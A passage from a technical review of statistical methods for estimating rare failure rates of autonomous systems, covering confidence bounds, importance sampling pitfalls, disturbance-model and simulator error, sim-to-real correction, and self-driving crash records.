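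The survey by Corso and colleagues gives a much looser bound for the same situation, based on Hoeffding's inequality. If the true rate is p₀ or higher, the probability of N clean runs is at most 2 exp(−2Np₀²). For a rate of one in a million, this bound requires 1.8 trillion clean runs, about 600,000 times as many as the exact bound. It is correct but too loose for planning a test, because Hoeffding's inequality covers any quantity between zero and one. It therefore allows for as much variation as a coin toss has, and rare failures vary far less.

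Even with the exact bound, a good policy can fail to qualify. A policy that fails on average once in ten million runs has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by a limit of one in a million, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million runs.

When some runs fail, the standard tool is the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. If k of N runs fail, the upper end of the interval is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which the probability of k or more failures is 2.5%. Four failures in a million runs give an interval of 1.1 to 10.2 failures per million runs, and 100 failures in 27 million runs give 3.0 to 4.5 per million. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, however rare failures are and however short the test is. The more familiar interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors,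 doesn't have this guarantee, and its width is zero when no runs fail.

The Bayesian alternative starts from a belief about the failure rate, usually a Beta(a, b) distribution, which becomes Beta(a + k, b + N − k) after k failures in N runs. This gives the probability that the rate is below a limit, which a Clopper–Pearson interval does not. But the answer depends on the starting belief. If that belief treats every rate as equally likely (a = b = 1), the 95% bound after N clean runs is again about 3/N. With another common choice, a = b = ½, it is about 1.9/N. A team could also include 2 million clean runs of the previous version in the starting belief and do only a million more. That assumes retraining introduced no new fault, which is often what the test is meant to check.

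### Certifying policies from 10,000 episodes

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) used Clopper–Pearson bounds in *CORE-RL* to decide whether a customer should accept a policy that a vendor supplies as a sealed program. They trained 12 policies, using four reinforcement learning algorithms on three simulated robots: a four-legged "ant", a car and a simple point robot. They counted an episode as a failure if the robot didn't complete its task or its total safety cost exceeded 100. Both criteria matter because one car policy always completed its task but exceeded the safety limit in 20% of episodes.

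Each policy ran for 10,000 episodes in each setting, with and without noise in its observations and actions. It passed a setting if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. GS and colleagues wanted 90% confidence that all of a policy's bounds, typically nine, held at once. They therefore used the standard Bonferroni correction, dividing the permitted 10% chance of error by nine, so each bound holds with about 99% confidence.

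Without noise, only two of the 12 policies passed. Both came from TRPO-Lagrangian, which penalises safety costs during training. The third policy from that algorithm narrowly missed passing, and the other nine had failure rates from 8% to nearly 100% of episodes.

| TRPO-Lagrangian policy | Failures observed | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.81% | 1.04% | Pass |
| Point robot | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |
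| Car | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |

The car failed narrowly, and chance could easily have changed the result. Without the correction, a single 90% bound would have been about 4.9%, and the car would have passed. The same policy did pass when the test added noise to its actions, with 4.4% failures and a bound of 4.9%. The noise probably didn't make the car safer, since each measured rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The rule protects the customer rather than the vendor. A policy that truly fails 4.6% of the time meets the 5% standard but would pass only about one such test in three.

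Choices made before the test affected the results much more than chance did. Adding random noise of 5% of each reading's range to the point robot's observations raised its failure rate from 2.9% to 39%. Cutting the permitted safety cost from 100 to 25, the limit used in training, raised the average upper bound on the ant's failure rate from 3% to 80% in one set of noise tests. GS and colleagues also used Hoeffding's inequality to calculate lower bounds on average reward. The point robot's average reward was 21.7, but its lower bound was −278, which is too low to be useful to a customer.

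### Half the failures and a small error bar

Clopper–Pearson intervals don't work for importance sampling, where failures carry different weights. Testers usually judge such an estimate by its apparent relative error, which they calculate from the spread of the weighted results. In the two-aircraft example, a good proposal has centres at (3, 3) for climbs and (−3, 3) for descents. Suppose the search for failures found only the climbs, and the testers centred the whole proposal on (3, 3).

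| After 1,800 runs | Both centres | Only (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 25% | 25% |
| Typical estimate, per million | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Apparent relative error | 10% | 10% |
| True relative error | 10% | about 120,000% |

The estimate with one centre is half the true rate, and the data show no sign of the error. The estimator is still unbiased because the proposal can produce a failing descent, but it does so only once in 2 billion runs. Such a failure would have an average weight of about 3,700, so a single one in a test of 1,800 runs would push the estimated failure probability to about 2, an impossible value. The testers could repeat the test hundreds of thousands of times without seeing such a result, yet these results account for half of the estimator's long-run average and nearly all of its variance.

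Large weights can reveal a poor proposal, as Corso and colleagues write, but only if the proposal sometimes reaches the failures it makes too unlikely. In the example it never does in practice, and no failure in the sample has a weight above 0.00012. Poor coverage always raises the true variance, but the testers can only calculate the variance of the runs they have.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that importance sampling can miss failures even when they are more common than the ones it finds. In the theorem, a system fails when a single normal variable is too high or too low, and the sampling distribution is centred on the upper limit. If the limits are 4 and −3, a test centred on 4 would give an estimate of 32 failures per million, while the true rate is about 1,400 per million. In an experiment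 with two separate groups of failures, the cross-entropy method with a single-peaked sampling distribution gave estimates about 50% too low, yet the reported relative error was below 5% in most cases. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30–40% too low. Adding a second peak to the cross-entropy method's sampling distribution largely fixed the problem.

Running the test until the apparent error is small doesn't help. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the apparent error will probably fall below the chosen tolerance after a number of runs that depends only on that tolerance, however hard the problem is. They also found that importance sampling typically needs about exp(D) runs, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the failure distribution and the proposal. For the one-centred proposal this is about 120,000 runs, but only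 one in 17,000 tests of that length would include a failing descent. The full theorem, set out in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026), has an extra error term for failures whose log-weights are far above average, which here are half of all failures. Testers can't calculate any of this beforehand, because D depends on the unknown failure distribution.

### Looking for what the test missed

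The most common check on importance sampling is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here the sums run over the failures, and w is a failure's weight. If all the weights are equal, the result is the number of failures, and if one weight dominates, it is close to one. In the example it is about 94 after 1,800 runs, with either one centre or two. The formula can show that a proposal fits badly where it samples, but not that it samples in too few places. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, built a sampler that scored 99% of the maximum while missing 87% of the distribution it was meant to cover. Xu also proved that a sampler gets a perfect score if it reproduces any part of the distribution exactly and ignores the rest. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, had already criticised the formula for relying on too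 many approximations.

*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) suggests counting how many peaks of a proposal make a distinct contribution. If testers allow two peaks and both settle on the climbs, the count will be close to one, which shows that the second peak is wasted but not whether a second failure mode exists.

Repeating the search from different starting points can reveal failure modes that a single search misses. If each search has a probability α of ending in a particular mode, R independent searches all miss it with probability (1 − α)ᴿ. If each search has an even chance of finding the descents, ten searches will all miss them about 0.1% of the time. But α measures how easy a mode is to find, which has little to do with how often it causes failures. If only 1% of searches lead to the descents, ten searches will all miss them about 90% of the time, even though the descents make up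 half of all failures.

Xu tried two warning signs that more searching is needed: the full set of searches finds noticeably more modes than a quarter of the searches did, or many modes are found only once. In 60 trials, 16 results showed neither sign, and 15 of those were accurate. In the exception, 32 searches found only four of eight modes, and a quarter of the searches had already found the same four, so there was no sign that any were missing. Xu's searches used slopes and curvatures, which a black-box simulator doesn't provide, although the counting would work with any search.

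Xu shows that no finite number of evaluations can prove that no mode is missing, because there could always be another peak between the tested points. But safety testers, unlike users of Xu's samplers, can draw directly from the disturbance model. If N₀ plain Monte Carlo runs contain no failure outside the known modes, the total probability of unknown failures is below about 3/N₀, with 95% confidence. This limits how much they can add to the failure rate, though it doesn't show where they are.

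Relatively few plain runs are needed to reveal a large mistake. With limits of 4 and −3, about 2,200 would have a 95% chance of exposing the missed failures. Smaller mistakes take far more runs to rule out. Showing that unknown failures add no more than a tenth to a rate of 3.6 in a million would take about 8 million plain runs. A defensive mixture has the same limitation. Even with a 10% share of plain runs, the one-centred proposal produces a failing descent only once in 5.5 million runs, so nearly every test of 1,800 runs would still give an estimate of half the true rate.

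### Upper bounds that allow for missed failures

Arief and colleagues avoid underestimates by counting a disturbance as a failure unless the tests have shown that it is safe. This requires an assumption they call orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a disturbance causes failure, so does any more extreme disturbance in the same direction. If the aircraft pass safely at (2.9, 4), for example, then every climb up to 2.9 with a sensor error between 0 and 4 must also be safe. The method has four steps:

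1. Collect safe and failing runs with any search method.
2. Mark as safe everything less extreme than a safe run, and treat the rest as failures.
3. Train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, and shift it until the network calls nothing safe that step 2 did not.
4. Find the most likely points along different parts of the boundary, centre a proposal on each, and estimate the probability of everything outside it.

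If the search never tested a descent, all descents count as failures and the bound is very large, so gaps in testing make the policy look worse. In a test on random walks, the upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability. Arief and colleagues also simulated a car following another whose driver changes speed at random. They report that checking whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million took 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo.

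The saving depends entirely on the monotonicity assumption. The car followed a standard formula rather than a learned policy, and the main evidence for monotonicity was plots showing two of the 15 random inputs at a time. Learned policies can easily violate this assumption. Policy B, from earlier, has one tiny defect at (3, 0) but passes at (4, 1), so this method would mark the defect as safe.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, from April 2026, gives a bound that needs no assumption about where failures are. The proposal must include a share of plain runs, so that no weight can exceed a maximum W. Then, with confidence 1 − β,

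failure rate ≤ estimate + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

V is the sample variance of the weighted results. (The printed theorem puts the last term under the root, but the proof gives this form.) The last term covers failures that the test never produced, so the bound holds even if the proposal misses a whole mode.

That protection requires many more runs when failures are rare. With a 10% share of plain runs, W is 10, and after 1,800 runs the last term alone is 4.8%. Plain Monte Carlo would give an upper bound of 0.17% after the same number of runs without a failure. Certifying a rate below one in a million with this formula would take at least 86 million runs, compared with 3 million failure-free runs of plain Monte Carlo. The paper's tests involved much more common failures. For a quadrotor that breaks its height limits in about 1.37% of runs, a million runs gave an upper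 bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain Monte Carlo.

A better formula could reduce the 86 million runs, but not below the 3 million that plain Monte Carlo needs. A proposal that tests some disturbances more often must test others less often, and those may include the ones that cause unknown failures. Estimating a rate of a few in a million from 1,800 runs is therefore possible only if the testers have reason to believe that the search found every important failure mode, and a small error bar is not such a reason.

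### When can testing stop?

The bounds for plain Monte Carlo assume that the team fixed the number of episodes in advance, but testers often look at the results before deciding whether to continue. GS and colleagues calculate that certifying a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. They suggest starting small and adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible. But if a tester checks at each of those four points and stops at the first pass, a policy that fails in exactly 5% of episodes will pass about 20% of the time, twice the 10% that 90% confidence allows.

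*AnyRank* (2026) gives the same warning about robot trials. The remedy is a confidence sequence, which *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on game-playing agents, defines as a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this property is equivalent to having a valid interval no matter when the tester decides to stop.

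One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets before every run that it will end safely. The odds are set to be fair if the failure rate is exactly one in a million. If the true rate is one in a million or higher, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the gambler has $20 and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. A gambler who stakes everything each time reaches $20 after 3 million clean runs, as in the rule for zero failures, but loses everything if a single run fails. Staking half the money each time takes longer, but a failure loses only half of it.

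| Failures seen | Runs needed if fixed in advance | Runs needed if the tester may stop at any time (half staked) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 6.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 7.4 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 8.8 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 12.9 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 19.9 million |

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses a betting method of this kind for policies that move from simulation to reality. Its guarantee holds only if the policy stays fixed during the test and is not trained on the test runs, so a team that repairs the policy after a failure has to start counting again.

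If there is no disturbance model, or failures are too rare to count, testers can measure how well their runs cover the space of disturbances. Corso and colleagues describe two measures of coverage. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no tested points. Star discrepancy is the largest difference, over all regions, between a region's share of the runs and its share of the volume.

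Unlike the effective sample size, dispersion would flag the missing descents, because the one-centred proposal leaves the whole area around (−3, 3) untested. But it would also flag the good proposal, which deliberately leaves the lower half of the space almost empty. These measures are better suited to judging the search for failures than the estimate of the failure rate. They also don't account for probability or the size of a defect. Even a grid of runs 0.1 apart has gaps 500 times as wide as policy B's defect. With a hundred disturbances, no feasible number of runs would fill the space.

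For long runs, testers can instead measure coverage of the states the system passes through. Many states may be unreachable, so coverage can level off far below 100%. Corso and colleagues describe a rule that stops testing when additional runs hardly increase coverage. This prevents endless testing, but coverage also stops growing when a search keeps returning to the same places. Xu's 32 searches did this with half of the modes still undiscovered.

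## What if the disturbance model or the simulator is wrong?

Confidence bounds account for chance, and some also account for failures that a search missed. They don't account for errors in the disturbance model or the simulator, which can change a failure rate far more than chance does. In the two-aircraft example, 27 million simulated encounters give an estimate of the failure rate with a relative error of 10%. But if real disturbances are 10% wider than the model assumes, the true rate is 5.6 times as high, and running more simulations would only narrow the confidence bounds around the wrong rate.

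### Where disturbance models come from

The simplest source of a disturbance model is expert judgement. The pedestrian model described earlier, for example, gives each acceleration a probability of 0.01 per step, a round number that somebody presumably chose rather than measured. Such a model is good enough for comparing search methods, but the failure rates it produces are of little use as estimates of real-world rates.

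A second source is recorded data, such as the radar tracks behind the ACAS X tests. Engineers choose a family of distributions, often normal ones, and fit its centre and width to the recordings. They can also train a neural network to generate similar disturbances, as with the traffic models built from recorded driving. A learned generator can capture patterns that a simple formula would miss, but it too has few extreme examples to learn from. Importance sampling also needs the probability density of each disturbance to calculate its weights, and some generators, including most diffusion models, don't readily provide it.

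Estimates of rare failure probabilities depend on the part of the model that the data support least. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) illustrates this with 124 recorded failure times of lithium-ion batteries. Very few of them lie in the tails, so any estimate of the probability of very early failure comes mostly from the fitted curve. The table shows how some modest errors would affect the two-aircraft example.

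| Real disturbances, compared with the model | Failures per million | Change |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3.6 | – |
| 10% narrower | 0.37 | a tenth |
| 10% wider | 20 | 5.6 times |
| Correlation of 0.3 between climbing and overestimated distance | 24 | 6.5 times |
| Same width, heavier tails | 69 | 19 times |

The last row replaces each normal distribution with a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. Disturbances more than two standard deviations from zero are almost equally common under both (4.6% of the time for the normal, 4.9% for the t), but those beyond three are more than four times as common under the t distribution. On average, 200 recorded encounters would contain 0.5 disturbances beyond three standard deviations under the normal distribution and 2.3 under the t distribution, so the recordings might not be enough to tell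 which is right.

Even if the normal shape is correct, 200 recordings determine each width only to within about 10%. Reducing the relative error in the failure rate to 10% would take nearly 10,000 recordings. Drawing disturbances directly from the 200 recordings instead of from the fitted curve would be worse. About 90% of the time, at least one of the two disturbances would never pass its limit in the recordings, so the estimated failure rate would be zero. The bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the same data, would then also give zero every time.

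How much the tails of the disturbance distribution matter depends on how failures happen. In *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, Huang, Lam and Liu (2024) studied failures that occur when the sum of many independent disturbances passes a limit. If the disturbances have light tails, the typical failure comes from many of them being somewhat larger than usual, and ordinary data describe that range well. If the tails are heavy, the typical failure comes from one very large disturbance, perhaps larger than any on record. In their heavy-tailed experiments, the bootstrap greatly understated the uncertainty even when the number of recordings approached one divided by the failure rate. Fitting a special curve to the largest observations helped somewhat but could introduce bias.

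### Reusing old runs under a new model

When better data arrive, engineers can often correct the failure rate without running the simulator again. The system's response to a given disturbance hasn't changed, only the probability of that disturbance. They can therefore weight the stored failures as in importance sampling, with the new model in the numerator:

w(x) = p_new(x) / q(x)

Here q(x) is the distribution the stored runs were drawn from, which for plain Monte Carlo is the old disturbance model. *Sample Recycling Method* (2021) credits a 2017 paper by Feng and Staum with a general version called "green simulation", which pools the output of all earlier experiments.

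Suppose the team has stored its 27 million plain encounters, including about 100 failures, and then learns that the disturbances are 10% wider than it assumed. A failure at (3, 3) gets a weight of 3.9, and one at (4, 4) gets a weight of 13. The reweighted estimate is about 20 failures per million encounters, with a relative error of 10.5%, only slightly higher than before. The 1,800 importance-sampling runs from the earlier test would give a somewhat lower error of 8.5%.

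Reweighting works even better when the new model is narrower. If the disturbances turn out to be 10% narrower, the stored runs give the new failure rate with a relative error of about 10%. Failures would then be so rare that even 27 million fresh runs would give a relative error of 32%. In a test with 10,000 stored samples and a narrower new distribution, *Probability measure changes in Monte Carlo simulation* (2018) found that the reweighted samples were as informative as about 6,600 drawn directly from the new distribution. Discarding surplus samples and running 3,227 new simulations brought that number back to 10,000. A team that expects to revise its disturbance model might therefore draw its original runs from a deliberately wide one.

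The weights are useless if the new disturbance model is much wider than the old one. In the two-aircraft example, the reweighted estimate from plain runs has infinite variance once the new standard deviation is more than 1.41 times the old one. Starting again takes little compute in that case. With disturbances 50% wider, failures occur about once in a thousand encounters, so 100,000 new runs are enough.

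Long runs are a more common obstacle, because each disturbance multiplies the run's weight by another factor. If the example had 98 more sensor errors that didn't affect the outcome, and the distributions of all 100 disturbances became 10% wider, the relative error would rise from 10.5% to 32%. With 498 extra sensor errors instead of 98, keeping the error at 10.5% would take 75,000 times as many stored runs as in the original example. Engineers can limit this growth in error by changing the model only for disturbances that the new data show it gets wrong.

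Reweighting the stored runs cannot account for a disturbance that the old model never produced. If a new sensor sometimes freezes for two seconds and the old one never did, the stored runs contain no information about how the policy responds to a freeze.

### A verified controller outside its assumptions

Mathematical proofs also depend on assumptions about disturbances, as Sinha and colleagues showed in 2020 while testing neural bridge sampling. They used a small neural network that drives a car out of a valley in MountainCar, a standard exercise. The engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Other researchers had formally verified that the network earns a reward above 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.4 if the car starts at rest.

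Sinha and colleagues kept the starting positions but drew the starting velocity from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01; the top speed is 0.07. In 50 million plain Monte Carlo runs, the controller fell short of the required reward about 16 times per million.

The proof was correct, but it covered only a velocity of exactly zero, which practically never occurs in the second test. A failure rate of 16 in a million is still very good for conditions outside the proof, and a failure here means a low reward, not a crash. But an engineer who read only the word "verified" would have expected no failures, and a test of a few thousand starts would probably have found none.

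A failure rate has the same limitation, because it includes only failures caused by disturbances in the model. Sinha and colleagues suggest that engineers calculate the highest failure rate over a set of models before operation, and complement this with software that detects conditions unlike those modeled during operation.

### The worst model nearby

Calculating that highest rate is called distributionally robust evaluation. Engineers keep their disturbance model p(x) as a best guess and consider every alternative p′(x) that is close to it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) sets out the version that measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

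maximise the failure rate under p′, subject to ∫ p′(x) log(p′(x) / p(x)) dx ≤ r

The alternatives form a "ball" of radius r around the model. The search looks hopeless, since it covers infinitely many distributions, but the answer depends only on r and the ordinary failure rate p. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, trace this result to work from the 2010s. The worst alternative makes every failing disturbance more likely by the same factor and every safe one slightly less likely. The highest failure rate, b, is therefore the solution above p of

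b log(b/p) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − p)) = r

For the two-aircraft example, take p = 3.6 in a million and r = 0.01. At b = 0.0019, the first term is about 0.0119 and the second about −0.0019, which add up to r. The bound is therefore 1.9 failures per thousand encounters, about 520 times the original rate.

A radius of 0.01 is reasonable. Widening both disturbances by 7% produces a model at that distance, and it would typically take about 300 recorded encounters to tell the two models apart with odds of 20 to 1. But that widening only raises the failure rate to 13 in a million. The bound is much higher because the worst model within the radius leaves ordinary encounters almost unchanged and puts all its extra probability where this policy fails. There is no reason to expect real disturbances to differ from the original model in that way.

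The bound also falls far less than the failure rate when the policy improves. For a policy that fails a thousand times less often, at 3.6 in a billion, the same radius gives a bound of 0.88 per thousand, about half the bound for the original policy. At these rates, the bound depends far more on the chosen radius than on the policy.

Other measures of distance give different answers, and some are more pessimistic. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, use the fact that the worst-case failure probability within a given Wasserstein distance of the original model equals the original model's probability of an enlarged failure region. In their Gaussian model, the ordinary failure rate falls exponentially as the failure region moves outward,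 but the worst-case rate falls no faster than one over the square of the region's distance from the centre. For heavy-tailed models, Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, found that the worst-case tail doesn't depend on how heavy the original tail was, so fitting that tail has no effect on the bound far from the centre.

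One remedy is to allow only plausible changes to the disturbance distribution. *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (2021) limits how far the probabilities of rare events may vary, and proves that this makes the set of alternative distributions less conservative. Birghila and colleagues describe an approach that keeps the well-measured centre of a distribution and requires the tail to fall in a smooth convex curve. Engineers can also forbid changes to how the disturbances are related. According to Huang, Lam and Liu, earlier work found that a single ball over all inputs can produce much heavier tails because it allows the inputs to depend on one another in the worst case.

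In the two-aircraft example, these choices matter more than anything about the policy:

| Alternatives allowed | Highest failure rate, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Normal distributions up to 10% wider | 20 |
| Kullback–Leibler radius 0.01, disturbances still independent | 60 |
| Kullback–Leibler radius 0.01, no other restriction | 1,900 |
| Wasserstein radius 0.1, no other restriction | about 5,000 |

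Assuming independence cuts the bound by a factor of about 30, but the assumption needs its own evidence. A sensor that errs more when the other aircraft climbs would violate it.

The unrestricted bound is therefore a poor basis for certification. To keep it below 10 in a million, the radius would have to be 0.0000037, and showing that the model is that accurate would take about 800,000 recorded encounters. With that many recordings, engineers wouldn't need the model. If they replayed the disturbances from 300,000 encounters in the simulator and saw no failures, the rule for zero failures would already put the rate below 10 in a million. It seems more useful to report the failure rate under a few specific alternatives, such as wider, correlated or heavier-tailed disturbances, because readers can judge whether a correlation of 0.3 is realistic far more easily than they can judge a divergence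 of 0.01.

### Correcting the simulator with real trials

Even a perfect disturbance model gives the wrong failure rate if the simulated system responds differently from the real one. If the real aircraft failed at 2.9 standard deviations instead of 3, the failure rate would nearly double.

*DreamFAR* (2026) describes a simulator that can stand in for a real robot arm, and compares the two on placing plates in a bin, throwing bottles away and folding a T-shirt. Each pairing of policy and task was run for 32 episodes in the simulator and 32 on the robot. Average progress in the two settings had a correlation of 0.71, but progress tended to be greater in the simulator. In one episode, the simulated arm reached each stage of folding the shirt 5 to 10 seconds before the real one. For safety testing, an optimistic simulator is more dangerous than a pessimistic one. The correlation is based on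 only six pairings, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to nearly perfect.

A team can correct such a bias by repeating some of the simulated trials in reality. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, adapted a statistical method called prediction-powered inference for this purpose. In its simplest form, the estimate has two parts:

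estimate = average of (real score − simulated score) over n matched trials + average simulated score over many other trials

The second part is precise because we can run many simulations, but it may be biased. The first part, called the rectifier, measures that bias. If the simulator scores every trial 0.1 too high, the rectifier is −0.1 and cancels the error. The combined estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, as long as both sets of trials come from the same distribution.

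Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, using 60 matched trials and hundreds of extra simulated objects. For a policy trained only to move a tomato, the real trials alone gave a 90% confidence interval 0.187 wide, on a scale from zero to one. Adding 700 simulations narrowed it to 0.16. The method requires the extra objects to come from the same distribution as the real ones, which was only approximately true here because they came from an online collection filtered to resemble the real objects.

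The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a closely related estimate that multiplies the simulated scores by a factor chosen to minimise the variance. With n matched trials, k extra simulations and a correlation of ρ between real and simulated scores, the variance is

(1 − ρ² k / (k + n)) × variance with n real trials alone

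Even with unlimited simulation, the variance can't fall below a share of 1 − ρ². The results of both teams follow this pattern:

| Test | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 0.995 | 83% |
| Robot arm, policy trained on one object | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Robot arm, general-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Four-legged robot, error in following a set speed | 0.07 | practically none |
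| Robot arm, general-purpose policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

The two rows for the general-purpose policy differ only in whether they include one starting position. The policy did poorly from that position both in simulation and on the robot, and this agreement accounted for most of the correlation. With that position excluded, the simulation results didn't predict which objects the robot would drop.

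For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They write that getting the same gain without simulation would have taken 38% more real trials, but they seem not to have counted the 50 of the 200 matched trials used for training. The variance fell by only about 6%, and a dozen more real trials would have reduced it as much.

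Later papers have built on the same idea. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the two-part estimate with simulated scenes reconstructed by 3D Gaussian splatting. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) instead uses simulations to bet, before each real trial, on whether the result will be above or below the running average, and gives more weight to trials with larger bets. Mahboob, Chen and Weng prove that this beats a plain average exactly when the reduction in variance exceeds the square of the bias it introduces. The simulator doesn't have to match reality closely to help, as long as it leads to good bets.

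### What matched trials can say about rare failures

All these methods estimate averages, and they help much less when the failure rate is a few in a million. Suppose 60 matched encounters all end safely, both in simulation and in reality. The rectifier is zero, but by the rule for zero failures, the simulator could still miss a real failure in up to 5% of encounters. To show that such failures occur less than once in a million encounters, the team would need 3 million real encounters, as many as it would need without a simulator.

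A high correlation doesn't solve this either. If the simulator reproduced 90% of real failures, and 90% of the failures it predicted were real, the correlation would be about 0.9, and unlimited simulation would cut the variance by 81%. Measuring the two-aircraft failure rate with a relative error of 10% would then take about 5 million real encounters instead of 27 million. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers average performance and may miss what matters most for safety.

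Engineers learn more about rare failures from real trials if they choose difficult ones. On a test track or in a laboratory, they can stage a dangerous starting position and weight the result as in importance sampling, using the simulator to decide which positions to stage. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* applies the formula from *Sim2Val* separately to the neighbourhood of each scenario, so it can correct a simulator that is too optimistic in one kind of situation and too pessimistic in another. It then chooses the next real trials where the corrected prediction is a bad outcome and few trials have been done. Like the other searches that don't track how likely each choice was, it gives no failure rate.

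Engineers can also compare safety margins instead of outcomes. Even a safe encounter has a margin, so a constant offset between simulated and real margins shows up long before the first real failure. If measurement noise in the margin has a standard deviation of 0.3, 36 matched encounters are enough to estimate the offset to within about 0.05. In the two-aircraft example, an uncertainty of 0.05 in where failure begins changes the failure rate by about 40% at most, which is small compared with the errors in the disturbance model. This calculation assumes that the offset is the same in ordinary encounters as in the extreme ones that cause failures. Engineers could test that assumption by staging a few encounters close to the predicted limit, with enough real separation to keep them safe.

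## What have these methods shown about self-driving cars?

Driverless taxis have now covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, so engineers can compare a car's simulated failure rate with real crashes. Such a comparison looked out of reach ten years ago, when *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule for zero failures, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

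| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale, and that developers would also need simulation and other methods. The fleet of Google's self-driving project, later Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

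### The road record by 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance at the 2013 national rate, so even with no deaths, Waymo would fall just short of the easiest standard for deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes. The table's figure of 11 billion miles is for an improvement of only 20%. If driverless cars prevented 80% of deaths, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show an improvement.

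Less severe crashes are common enough to compare already. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

These figures come from Waymo itself, but anyone can check its crash counts against the reports that federal rules require it to file. The figures for human drivers are estimates, which Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive. It also raises the injury figure because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74% but remain large.

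An independent study also found fewer crashes, though the reduction for crashes in general was smaller. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the crash narratives and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these, 68% fewer than human drivers over the same distance, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher.

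The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported two caveats. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in that period, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries.

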